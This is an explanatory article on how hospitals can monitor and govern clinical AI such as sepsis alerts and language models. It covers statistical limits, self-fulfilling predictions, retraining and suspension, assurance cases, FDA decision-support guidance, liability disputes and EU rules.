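Hospitals need limits that separate real changes from ordinary variation. If a model normally flags 14% of 3,000 encounters a month, it flags about 420. Chance alone would rarely take the monthly count below about 360 or above 480, so the hospital should investigate if the count reaches 600.

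Sensitivity takes much longer to check. Those 3,000 encounters include about 99 sepsis cases, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% could easily go unnoticed for a month or two.

Changes in how often staff override alerts are hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the alerts have become less accurate or that staff are tired of them, while a fall may mean that staff have stopped checking them. Asking a doctor to review a random sample of accepted and dismissed alerts, without knowing which are which, would help to distinguish these explanations.

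Some burdens on patients don't show up in any of these measures. Andrea Downing, who leads the patients' rights group the Light Collective, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A hospital could count at least the extra visits and tests.

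Language models need an additional check, because a medical product may run on a general model that another company controls. The law firm Katten notes that a device maker may have to monitor this underlying model as well as its own software. One way is to run the same test cases through the product every week and look for changes in the answers.

### When clinicians act on the alerts

Once staff respond to a model's alerts, its apparent accuracy depends partly on what they do. For example, a model in silent mode might flag 60 of 100 patients who develop sepsis, along with 340 who don't. If the alerts were live for the same patients, early antibiotics might prevent organ failure in 20 of the 60. Those 20 would not meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, so their alerts would count as false alarms.

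| | Silent mode | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 10% |

The model hasn't changed and 20 patients have avoided organ failure, but both measures have fallen, and the model would no longer meet the silent-mode pass marks. Self-fulfilling predictions can cause the opposite error, making a model look better than it is.

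Retraining on the live data would make things worse. The new model would learn that patients like those 20 are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective, and it might stop flagging them.

The results of the silent run are therefore worth keeping for comparison and retraining, though they become outdated as patients and treatments change. A hospital could get fresh data by randomly hiding a small share of alerts, but this would put some patients in danger and is hard to defend unless there is real doubt about whether the alert helps. It could instead compare patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it, which doesn't require hiding any alerts. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one triggers alerts, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. This comparison doesn't measure the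 alert's effect on patients with very high scores.

### Who may retrain a model or switch it off

Switching a model off should be much easier than changing it. One named clinician should be able to suspend a sepsis alert the same day, without waiting for a committee. Staff should also know how to look for sepsis in the meantime, because a ward that has relied on alerts for two years may have stopped doing its own regular checks.

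A retrained model is in effect a new model, even if its average accuracy stays the same. The research on prediction instability showed that retraining can move individual patients across the treatment threshold. The hospital should run the old and new versions silently on the same recent patients, review the patients on whom they disagree, and keep the old version available.

A hospital that retrains Epic's sepsis model has to test the result itself, but the manufacturer usually controls changes to a regulated device. US manufacturers can include a predetermined change control plan when they apply for authorisation. The plan describes future changes and how the company will test them, and the company can then make those changes without applying again.

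Dataset shift can make a model less accurate even if the model is locked, meaning it doesn't change by itself. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that locked models may not need monitoring after release, according to MedTech Dive, but that argument doesn't account for dataset shift.

### Reporting standards and assurance cases

Researchers have agreed on checklists of what a study of a medical model should report. The main ones suit different steps:

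| Standard | Type of study | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a prediction model, including in silent mode | 27 items, covering the data, outcome labels, missing values, calibration and fairness |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, including how users behaved and what errors occurred |
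| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | 14 items added to the usual trial checklist, including the software version and how staff used its output |

These checklists make a study easier to judge, but they don't set a standard that the model must meet, so a paper could satisfy every item in TRIPOD+AI and still describe a useless model.

An assurance case uses such evidence to argue for a specific claim of safety. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions that connect them. For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that patients on adult wards are at least as safe with the alert as without it. That could depend on these smaller claims:

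- The model flags enough patients early enough to help them (evidence: the silent run).
- False alerts don't keep nurses from other patients who need them (evidence: the pilot).
- Nurses still notice sick patients whom the model misses (evidence: the display test).
- The hospital would notice if the model got worse (evidence: a drill in which engineers feed the monitoring system altered data).

Writing this down exposes gaps. If the pilot ran only during the day, the second claim depends on nights being no different, which a reader can challenge. Safety engineers in nuclear power, rail and aviation have long written such safety cases, and England's health service has asked for them for clinical software for more than a decade.

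The weakness of a safety case is that its writers begin with the conclusion they want. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people working on it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

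The pneumonia team could have written a persuasive assurance case for its neural network, citing thousands of test patients, and the format would not have required anyone to ask about asthma. A hospital can reduce this risk by having a separate group look for flaws in the case and by listing in advance the findings that would make the hospital withdraw the claim, but neither step helps with a danger that nobody thinks of.

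### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA regulates medical devices and the companies that make them, and leaves most of these local checks to hospitals. Its authorisation is limited evidence that a device helps patients, since very few of the 1,357 authorised AI devices seem to have had a trial focused on patient outcomes. Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

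The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a new version on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, gives the four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
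3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

An image reader such as Transpara fails the first condition, so it is a device. Whether risk scores and language models are devices may depend on the fourth. The FDA recommends that developers meet that condition by describing in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing values.

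The FDA says that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same tool if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. By the same logic, an alert meant to bring a nurse to the bedside within 30 minutes would be a device.

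Software developers have objected that the FDA reads too much into the law. The statute's fourth condition doesn't mention urgency. In 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw an earlier version of the guidance, arguing that it strayed from the statute. The 2026 version is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

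The research on reliance suggests a different criticism, that clinicians who can review advice may not review it well. Radiologists in the mammography experiment could see the images but still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but they don't generally have to show that clinicians catch errors.

The recommended description may not explain much. A doctor could read that a sepsis model combines hundreds of decision trees trained on 250,000 visits and still not know why one patient scored 60. The guidance says showing how the logic applied to the patient will help. This is easy for a tool that matches patients to a published guideline but hard for a large set of trees.

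Urgency also only partly indicates how dangerous an error would be. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer. The doctor has time to check the list against a guideline, which is a safeguard, but a poor choice of chemotherapy can be as deadly as a missed case of sepsis.

### Generative AI and the dispute over responsibility

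Clinicians have gained access to language models largely outside this system. OpenEvidence is widely used, but MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA began to address this in August 2026 with a discussion paper. The page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper would rate a product's risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from only informing to acting alone, and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Developers would first test the product on standard cases, then confirm the results in a more realistic way, such as with past patients, actors playing patients or "shadow deployment" (another name for silent mode).

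Lenz, who advises device companies, points out that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that determine the pass marks. This is a serious gap, because a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same question. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this with other devices.

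The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to the FDA's idea of testing a model's "competency" as if the model were a doctor in training. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The evidence on exam questions supports that preference, since models that do well on factual questions can still do much worse on questions about patients. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when silent testing would be enough. It might be enough for software that barely influences decisions, but it can't show how doctors respond to advice.

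Commenters also disagreed about who should do the monitoring, as they had in an earlier consultation that closed in December 2025. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for monitoring standards for vendors, matched to each product's risk. According to MedTech Dive, the association argued that opaque models make flaws hard for hospitals to find and that some rural hospitals lack the staff for monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, replied that existing quality rules are sufficient.

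The hospitals are right about small sites, as the sample sizes above show. But a vendor can't know that a laboratory machine has changed, or what happened to a patient, unless the hospital shares its data, so monitoring by vendors alone wouldn't work. The association also asked the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than clinical decision support, which could leave many risk scores without the vendor monitoring the association wants.

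The debate about monitoring is partly about who is to blame when a product causes harm. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, went further in November by calling for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended harms a patient. Under its policy, hospitals, insurers or vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products that doctors have to use.

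A contract can currently protect a developer from liability. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. OpenEvidence's terms of use also leave these decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and targets the contract clauses vendors use to shift liability to others.

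Dividing responsibility makes sense because different parties can prevent different errors. If a sepsis model learned to rely on doctors' antibiotic orders, the developer was best placed to notice. If it receives lactate results in the wrong units, the hospital should have caught the mistake in silent mode. If a doctor ignores a patient who is plainly getting worse because the model's score is low, the doctor should answer for at least part of the harm. Doctors would have less reason to check the model's advice if they were never held responsible, but if they were responsible for everything, developers and hospitals would have less reason to fix faults that no doctor could see.

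### European rules and dates

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device that an independent body must assess before sale. The EU's AI Act classes such devices as high-risk if they use AI, which adds duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. European law has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can review.

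Those extra duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. For medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The date is earlier, December 2, 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place.

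Once the duties apply, they will cover some of the steps described above. Makers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign competent staff to oversee each system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they will have to suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities.

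Device makers wanted to avoid following two sets of rules. The European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into device law, which would have given manufacturers one route to approval. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned in March that this would leave medical AI with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk duties. The trade group MedTech Europe reports that the national governments' position prevailed, so both laws apply in parallel.

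That may not last, because the new law lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Europe is moving closer to what US doctors' groups want on responsibility for errors. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective model without proving negligence. If the model's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely. Patients can still sue a doctor or hospital for negligence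 under national law.
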